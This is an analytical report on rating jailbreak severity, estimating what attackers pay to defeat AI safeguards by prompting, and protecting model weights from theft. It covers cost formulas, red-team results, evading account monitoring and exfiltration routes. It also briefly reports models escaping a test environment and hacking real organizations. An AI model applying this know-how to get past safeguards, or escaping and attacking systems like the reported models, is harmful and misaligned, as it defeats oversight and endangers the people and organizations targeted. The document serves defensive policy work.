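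Combining a jailbreak's harm with how easy it is to find can make a level hard to interpret. A CJS-2 jailbreak might be devastating but very hard to find, or mild but widely known, and these cases call for different responses. Publishing the four scores beside the level would mostly solve this. It would also suit analysts like the CVSS user who valued the questions but disliked the scoring.

The draft's discoverability axis gives a jailbreak a 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted finder keeps it secret. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in an afternoon and reports privately therefore scores 0, although the next person to look may also find it in an afternoon. The researcher's silence makes a copied attack less likely, but it does nothing to stop an independent discovery. The scale could fix this by scoring how hard the technique was to find separately from how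 many people know it.

The draft also rates jailbreaks as more severe if they help experts. Assessors ask whether the output is useful to people who already know how to hack, "and not only novices." This makes sense in cybersecurity, where tools for beginners have existed for decades and an expert with a better tool can do a lot of damage. But total harm depends on how many people a jailbreak helps as well as how much harm each one does. The ransomware seller who apparently could not have built the core of the product without Claude was a novice in this sense. If a jailbreak let thousands of such people do what experts already do with public tools, an assessor who compared its output only with those tools could score the gain at zero. The assessor would find a gain by comparing it with what the same beginners could achieve without the jailbreak.

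### What addition can hide

Adding scores can understate the severity of a jailbreak that few people could use but that would do enormous harm. Two invented cases illustrate this, assuming every CJS axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gets a model to help a skilled team disable a power grid, but works for only one target and takes months to find. The other slightly speeds up routine hacking for anyone who copies a prompt from a forum.

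| | Grid jailbreak | Forum jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 13 |

The forum jailbreak comes out far ahead. The zero rule doesn't help, because its gain is small but not zero.

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, which partly justifies adding the scores, since adding works for logarithms. But the sum is right only if a point stands for the same multiple on every axis. If each point meant a threefold increase, the forum jailbreak would be 3<sup>8</sup>, or about 6,600, times as bad as the grid jailbreak, and the three-point difference in capability gain would count for only a factor of 27. The gap between a minor nuisance and a national blackout is surely much larger than that. If each point of capability gain meant a hundredfold increase and the other axes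 stayed at threefold, the same three-point difference would count for a factor of a million, and the grid jailbreak would be nearly six times as bad as the forum one.

JEF has the same weakness and no override. A jailbreak that works across every company, model and subject and produces output of 70% quality scores 9.1. One that gives flawless help with a nerve agent, but only on one model out of ten and on no other subject, scores 3.65.

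Anthropic's answer to cases like the grid jailbreak is the authority to raise a level, for example when a narrow or unreliable technique produces one very dangerous output. This probably works when a single team reads every report carefully. It works less well when reports pile up and staff sort them by provisional level, because the severe case then starts near the bottom and someone has to notice it there. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, and SSVC's is the most useful here. With a decision tree, the developer could first ask whether the worst plausible output would help someone kill people on a large scale, and treat every "yes" as urgent regardless of the other answers. This would cause false alarms unless the question were strictly defined, because testers can describe almost any jailbreak of a biology or hacking safeguard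 as a step toward catastrophe.

### When other models set the baseline

Both Anthropic and CNAS rate a jailbreak lower if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so one careless developer can lower the scores of jailbreaks of every other developer's models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. FAR.AI concluded that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If Grok will help with a task, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with it adds little, and it could score zero on Anthropic's scale.

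That is correct as a description of one fix. Blocking the task on Fable 5 would mostly send attackers to Grok and burden honest users. Anthropic argues that finding flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers, so if many available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. This argument is strongest for software, where the owner can install a patch. It is much weaker for biological weapons, which have no quick patch, but the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks.

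Scoring a jailbreak only by the harm it adds beyond what other models already allow fails when every developer does it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models with the same vulnerability, and attackers who can use any one of them will do $30 million of damage. Fixing the first model prevents none of the damage, and neither does fixing the second, because attackers can still use the third. Only the last fix prevents the $30 million. While all three models are vulnerable, each company can truthfully report that its own vulnerability adds no harm, and if all of them act on that, none will fix its model.

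A single jailbreak that works on many models makes this worse. The draft doesn't specify whether another model counts as an available tool if the attacker has to jailbreak it first. If it does count, each developer could give a capability gain of zero to a technique that broke every leading model. JEF handles this case better. It would rate the same technique near the top, because 40% of its score depends on how many companies and models a technique affects.

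Several remedies exist. 0DIN won't accept a jailbreak that works only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, which it considers too willing to break their own rules. A scale like Anthropic's could likewise leave the worst-guarded models out of the baseline. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defenses that leading developers already use. If a company met that standard, other developers could no longer use its weak safeguards to excuse their own. Developers can also fix vulnerabilities that score zero, as Anthropic did with Amazon's, though the order against its models gave it an unusually strong reason.

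The baseline also changes over time. If each new model adds only a little to what the previous one could do, every jailbreak can score low while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed the choice of a baseline among the open questions and suggested that common industry practices might help. One option is to score capability gain twice, against the tools available now and against those available on a fixed earlier date. Developers need the first score to decide what to patch this week, while governments need the second to tell whether the overall danger is growing.

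### Who does the scoring

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's finding had no capability gain and would be CJS-0 under the draft. Anthropic had therefore helped write a rule that would have decided the dispute in its favor. That doesn't make the rule wrong. Anyone with access to the weaker models and Amazon's report could repeat the tests, and Amazon is also a partner working on the scale. But developers generally have an interest in low scores, and the rule against lowering a level is a weak protection because a developer can score the four axes low to begin with.

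Outside testers have long complained about how developers respond to jailbreak reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that these developers listen, but dispute how severe a finding is, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

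The people who find jailbreaks have an interest in how severely their findings are rated. 0DIN pays for a submission only if the output passes a quality threshold, which gives researchers a reason to make their results look as good as possible. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also builds its own models, so it could gain or lose from a severe rating.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce each reported jailbreak and variations on it, test it on models from across the industry, assess its severity and decide what to make public. Testing variations would show what else a technique can unlock, which Amazon's report left open. Testing many models would establish the baseline without relying on the developer's word. But the government isn't neutral either. Three months before the Fable 5 order, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic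 a "supply-chain risk," as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) noted. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may have its own uses for a jailbreak that nobody else knows about.

Anthropic has offered some outside checks. It promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, opened a program through which researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks, and invited criticism of the draft. It also wants governments to use a shared scale when they decide whether to act, which would make every score more consequential. Companies already argue over CVSS labels that carry legal duties, and a developer would have much more reason to argue for CJS-3 if its model could go offline at CJS-4.

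Even assessors with no stake in the result may disagree. CVSS users disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings, and the CJS scale requires harder judgments, such as what every other available model can currently do. Before a government ties any action to a severity level, several independent teams should score the same set of jailbreaks without seeing each other's scores.

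## What it costs to defeat safeguards by prompting

Experts can measure the resources needed to find a jailbreak even if they disagree about how severe it is. Some testers count the money spent on queries in an automated search, and others count the hours a skilled person needs.

### The price of an automated search

Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In tests that ended in July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five fields, with 72 in each. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

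To put a price on this, the researchers imagined an economical attacker who tests each candidate eight times and drops it if it works less than half the time. A candidate that survives gets 95 more tests. The total of 103 is usually enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes, so the expected cost is

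cost = *c* × (8 + 95 × *s*) × *k* × *u*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first eight tests, and *k* is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. The factor *u* corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks are all versions of one idea, the attacker has one idea to find by chance instead of ten, so *u* is greater than 1.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02 and 5% of candidates survive the first tests. Each candidate then takes 8 + 4.75 = 12.75 attempts on average. If the attacker expects to try 200 candidates and the correction is 1.5, the cost is

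0.02 × 12.75 × 200 × 1.5 = $76.50

The search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the formula's result for each field and how many harmful requests with no jailbreak the companies' filters blocked before the model could answer.

| Field | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
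| Biological | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost was over $14,200 in every field.

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found (63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini). This average counts every near-copy as a separate success, so the formula is a better guide for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also presents $58 as enough to get harmful information in every field, but in the technical results a jailbreak had to work in only one field to count, and none was universal in biology.

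The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. An attacker who skipped the first eight tests and gave every candidate the full 103 would typically pay $925 for Grok instead of $164, and $3,300 for Gemini instead of $393. The models stayed in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

### What "over $14,200" means

If no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers used a statistical rule instead. After *n* straight failures, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, probably no more than three in 1,000 would work, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. The rule gives a cost of $14,200 for FAR.AI's tests.

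This number therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did as well as on how strong the safeguards are. Twice as many failures would have doubled it without making any model safer. The number also doesn't show that Grok's biology safeguards are as good as Fable 5's, though both have the same entry. It is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay less, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks made from other building blocks.

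### Why biology was harder

The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro withstood the attacks in biology but failed in the other four fields, most likely because their developers had put strong filters in front of the models for biology and much weaker ones, or none, for the rest. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier. A developer can apparently fix the safeguards for one field within a single release and leave the others vulnerable.

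Filters alone don't explain how much it costs to break a model's safeguards in a given field. Grok's filters blocked 39% of chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest field to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked only about 1% of chemical requests, but the model itself refused the others. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it helps to have both filters and model refusals. An early version of that model, with its biology classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. Versions with full safeguards refused them throughout, and OpenAI corrected the weaker version after SecureBio reported the problem.

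Grading errors may also have made biology look safer than it was. FAR.AI used AI graders, which missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. If such misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would seem to work on only two-thirds of them, below the 75% mark. But the graders also missed 27% of successes in explosives, where the search still found universal jailbreaks, so these errors probably explain only a small part of the difference.

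### What an expert adds

Of the expert red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000. An attacker trying random combinations would need about 16 tries to find one that works on Grok and about 56 for Gemini. With the expert's list, one or two tries would usually be enough for either model. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more fields at once.

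The expert mostly succeeded in the same fields as the random search and found nothing that worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With these building blocks, expertise made weak models easier to break but didn't get past strong safeguards. The price doesn't include the expert's pay, but hiring an expert would save little money on a model that an automated search can break for a few hundred dollars.

### A minimum standard, and what the test leaves out

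FAR.AI's cost figures cover only query fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team of researchers to build. Timm and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models, not as the price a real attacker would pay. The graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, but not whether it was correct or would help an attacker more than existing tools do. All the tests were chat exchanges, so they don't show how hard it is to get a model to carry out a long task as an agent.

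The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which adjust each attempt based on the model's last response. Timm and colleagues left them out because they cost much more to run, but acknowledge they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The lower bound of $14,200 therefore excludes the attacks most likely to work on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave describes the test as a minimum that any released model should pass.

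FAR.AI turned this into its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably defeat a model's safeguards in any of the five fields. The researchers recommend input and output filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Other companies already use such defenses, so a developer that fails the standard can't claim that the problem is unsolved. Passing shows only that cheap, well-known attacks don't reliably work.

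There is no broader agreement on what makes a safeguard good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that developers have no accepted way to judge biological safeguards or compare them across models. If safeguards were scored only on attacker cost, a model that refused everything would also get the best score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, but it doesn't estimate what an attacker would have to spend.

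### Newer models

FAR.AI's prices are for the models of July 2026, and developers have released several newer ones since. In August the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* later ranked Grok 4.7 third, so the low price of defeating Grok's safeguards may already be out of date.

Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month and found mostly stable behavior, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Reports of measured costs should therefore include the date as well as the model name.

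Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 of them to get one harmful answer about biology from GPT-6.2 Astra. This is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. All three models were slightly easier to break in biology than in chemistry, so FAR.AI's finding that biology was better protected may not hold for other models or attacks.

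Gray Swan also runs public contests, which show that skill varies widely among attackers. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 of them ever broke a model. In the November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Cost in expert hours

A skilled person can study how a model responds and change the attack accordingly, which FAR.AI's search could not do. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that, around the time of GPT-5, this took experts at Britain's AISI five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time needed to break some developers' models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, but AISI still broke every system it tested.

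More capable models were not much harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributed the improvement in resistance to developers' engineering work on safeguards. This agrees with FAR.AI's results, in which four leading models from the same period differed widely in resistance.

Anthropic has measured its own classifiers in more detail. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check users' questions and another to check the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of that type with newer ones that judge each answer together with the question. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more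 than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

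Four attacks on the older system got it to answer all eight questions, and the testers who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the single-classifier system did so, and it took 100 hours. The improvement is probably real, but the numbers are small. There is about a one in five chance that a system no better than the old one would have produced two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The reported hours also exclude the time spent by testers who found nothing.

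In more than 1,700 hours of testing on the final version, nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. If every tester's hour is equally productive, the rule used for the $14,200 bound implies an average of more than 560 hours per universal jailbreak. The final version was harder to break than the 2025 system but did not block more honest users, since it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

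Attackers with better tools can outperform these testers. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, one run of an automated attack produced 135 variants, which got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers, depending on the model. FAR.AI excluded this attack from its test because it is adaptive.

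Hours of work can be roughly converted to dollars at the $500,000 Google salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used, which is about $250 an hour. At that rate, ten minutes costs about $42, seven hours $1,750, 27 hours $6,750 and 100 hours $25,000. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford $25,000. The novices whom Clymer and colleagues considered have less than $30,000, so it would take most of their budget, and they would also have to find an expert willing to help.

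### What happens when someone shares a jailbreak

FAR.AI's low prices already reflect sharing, because other people had invented and published most of the techniques. FAR.AI says some were the kind a person could find in about 15 minutes of searching.

By patching jailbreaks and banning accounts, developers can reduce the time attackers save by sharing jailbreaks. The table starts from the 100 hours that one of Anthropic's testers needed and keeps the earlier figure of three hours to apply a jailbreak to a new task. The other numbers are invented. After a patch, each user spends ten hours reworking the jailbreak, then loses four accounts to bans and spends two hours replacing each one.

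| Situation | Hours per person |
|---|---|
| One person finds and uses the jailbreak | 103 |
| 200 people share it before a patch | 3.5 |
| 200 people share it, and each has to rework it after a patch | 13.5 |
| The same, with four bans each | 21.5 |

Together, the patch and the bans make reuse take about six times as long, because each user has to deal with them individually. Reuse still takes only a fifth as long as starting from nothing. If a patch blocked the underlying method rather than one version of it, everyone would again need the full 103 hours.

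A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. It can find public ones by reading forums, but a small group that keeps a jailbreak private may go on using it until monitoring catches them. Outside researchers could report more of these private methods, but Gleave says they are discouraged by confidentiality agreements that may stop them from publishing and by uncertain legal protection, since the testing itself breaks developers' usage rules. Every day of delay gives more people time to use the jailbreak with 3.5 hours of work.

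Monitoring also makes vulnerabilities more costly to find. Anthropic's testers sent tens of thousands of queries for each serious vulnerability they found. A real attacker would have to send that many suspicious messages without losing access, perhaps by spreading them over many accounts. Neither FAR.AI's prices nor the testers' hours include the cost of keeping that access.

### Whether a jailbroken model is less capable

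An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still get worse answers than the model could otherwise give. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss. Harmful answers are hard to grade, so the researchers used math problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse these questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school math problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. To make sure the rewording itself wasn't confusing the model, they also wrote versions about things like unicorns and kept only the problems the model solved in that form.

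They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. Among the eight jailbreaks tested, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even though some with very different taxes were about equally good at getting past refusals.

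*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic, repeated the measurement on newer Claude models. Most of its jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers used five sets of science questions, tried ten ways of asking for the answers, and kept the best score for each jailbreak. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost only 7.7%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

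The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Even in 2025, some jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of a model's answers, and an attacker with a choice would prefer those. The relevant measure for safety is the smallest loss of quality among the jailbreaks that get past the safeguards, which is now close to zero for the strongest models. The newer study leans toward the worst case, because an attacker without an answer key couldn't tell which of ten answers was best. It also covers only Claude models and multiple-choice questions. But Anthropic had earlier taken some comfort from the poor quality of jailbroken answers, so its researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result to the contrary.

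Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that had no refusal training, a few of the jailbreaks cut performance on an agent task by 40% on average. Small losses at each step can add up to a figure like that. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a jailbreak makes each step 7.7% less likely to succeed, the whole task succeeds 55% less often. With a 2% loss per step, it succeeds only 18% less often. The paper advises developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe. That advice seems right even for long tasks if the attacker has the best automated methods.

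## Attacks that use the model's weights: theft and open release

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak. The classifiers that screen questions and answers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so the attacker can run the model without them. The attacker can also train the model to stop refusing. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't spot a suspicious pattern, ban an account or fix a vulnerability, and it can't take the weights back.

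A few attackers might steal a model's weights. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them for free. An attacker can also copy some of a guarded model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers.

### What a theft demands

For its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. The study lists 38 techniques that could help a thief reach a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees, and sorts attackers into five categories by what they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same categories to the theft of AI companies' technical know-how.

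| Category | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an employee's access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled staff |
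| 4. Standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, for a handful of operations |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than crime syndicates, but RAND put both groups in the same category because a company has to invest about as much to stop either.

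Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop attackers in the first three categories, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard state operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

SL1 is ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login and access logs. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers and encrypts them in transit. SL3 requires it to reduce the number of people with access, have them use software that makes the weights hard to copy, and run a program to detect insider threats. At SL4, it isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them.

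A limit on outgoing data works because the model's files are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in under six hours over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. If the hardware lets out only 0.1 megabytes a second, which is still a lot of text, the same theft would take about 230 days.

Category 4's budget of $10 million is 400 times the $25,000 that 100 hours of expert jailbreaking would cost at the Google wage used earlier. Theft costs a state less than this comparison suggests because, as RAND points out, states reuse their tools. A $500,000 exploit used on 50 targets costs $10,000 per target. States can also afford many operations. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, enough for 40 to 80 operations at the top of category 4.

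The experts rated how likely a single operation would be to carry out each technique against an average technology company, but a state could try more than once. If it ran ten operations against AI developers, each with a 5% chance of reaching the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. Many of those with a national security background said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks. The lack of known state thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

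### What the thief gains

Running a stolen model is cheap compared with building one. RAND put the cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or less than $7 for a million words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with few users would pay more per word than a large company does, because rented machines cost money even when idle, but running the model would still cost far less than the break-in. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. This is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them.

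Theft may also give attackers access to unreleased models, which the public can't jailbreak. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards and had limited its employees' use of it. Until the model's release, misuse would have to come through an insider, an outside tester or a thief. Holding a model back therefore makes the security of its weights more important, since the reason for the delay is that the model would be dangerous without better safeguards.

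### Leaks and break-ins so far

The clearest losses of weights were leaks. According to RAND, at least one leading model had leaked irretrievably by 2024, and perhaps a second. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the other model. Both models ended up on the open internet, while a spy agency that stole weights would be unlikely to publish them. A careless or rebellious person with access may therefore be a bigger danger than a foreign government when the concern is misuse by large numbers of people.

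In several later incidents, unauthorized people gained access to AI companies' systems, though nobody has reported that any of these incidents exposed a leading model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced a limited release. As described, Anthropic could still cut off the group's use of the model, which it could not have done if the group had copied the weights.

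In October 2026, criminals twice breached Fireworks, a company that provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second attack they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and from there reached internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data." Fireworks described the group behind the first attack as financially motivated. A developer that places its models with outside companies depends on their security as well as its own.

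Later that month, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic told The Washington Post that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup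 Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

The two companies still disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and didn't disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum. Both have an interest in the dispute, since Cathedral is a new company that sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. By either account, the agents got through an outer layer quickly, but this is weak evidence of how long they would have needed to reach the weights, which a company at SL3 keeps on separate, closely watched machines.

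The other October case involved an insider. OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on September 30, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, security cameras showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times without permission to use it. The complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

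Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that know-how is harder to protect than weights because it sits in people's heads, messages and documents, and a short conversation can give it away. A microphone is enough to capture an idea, though not terabytes of weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Stealing know-how doesn't give the thief a working model, so know-how is mostly useful to companies and states that can afford to train their own.

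### What developers say they can stop

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. The security standard does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider, or about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing. These exclusions correspond to RAND's category 5 and the targeted part of category 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies in general at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states.

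Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what such groups could already do. That argument was reasonable for a model that mainly helped amateurs, but it is hard to make for Anthropic's Mythos. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that, according to a US official, Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further and told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems," but the official cautioned that finding flaws so quickly didn't mean the model could exploit them in the same time. Even if the official's more modest account is right, a foreign intelligence service with excellent hackers would want this model.

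AI is also making break-ins easier. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company. Anthropic disclosed that month that Claude models had hacked real organizations in three incidents during its own tests. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If AI agents let ten people do the work of 100, a crime syndicate would have the labor of a category 4 operation, though it would still lack a state's legal cover and its power to intercept communications. A company that designed its defenses for ten human professionals would then face a stronger opponent.

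Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for data centers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protecting know-how at the top two levels with shielded rooms, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think companies might be unable to do some of this without government help. Weights are easier to protect than know-how because the company can keep them in one place and few people need to read the files directly. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not harm followed. A rule like that would help outsiders learn how often theft happens, at least when the company notices.

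### How far open models trail

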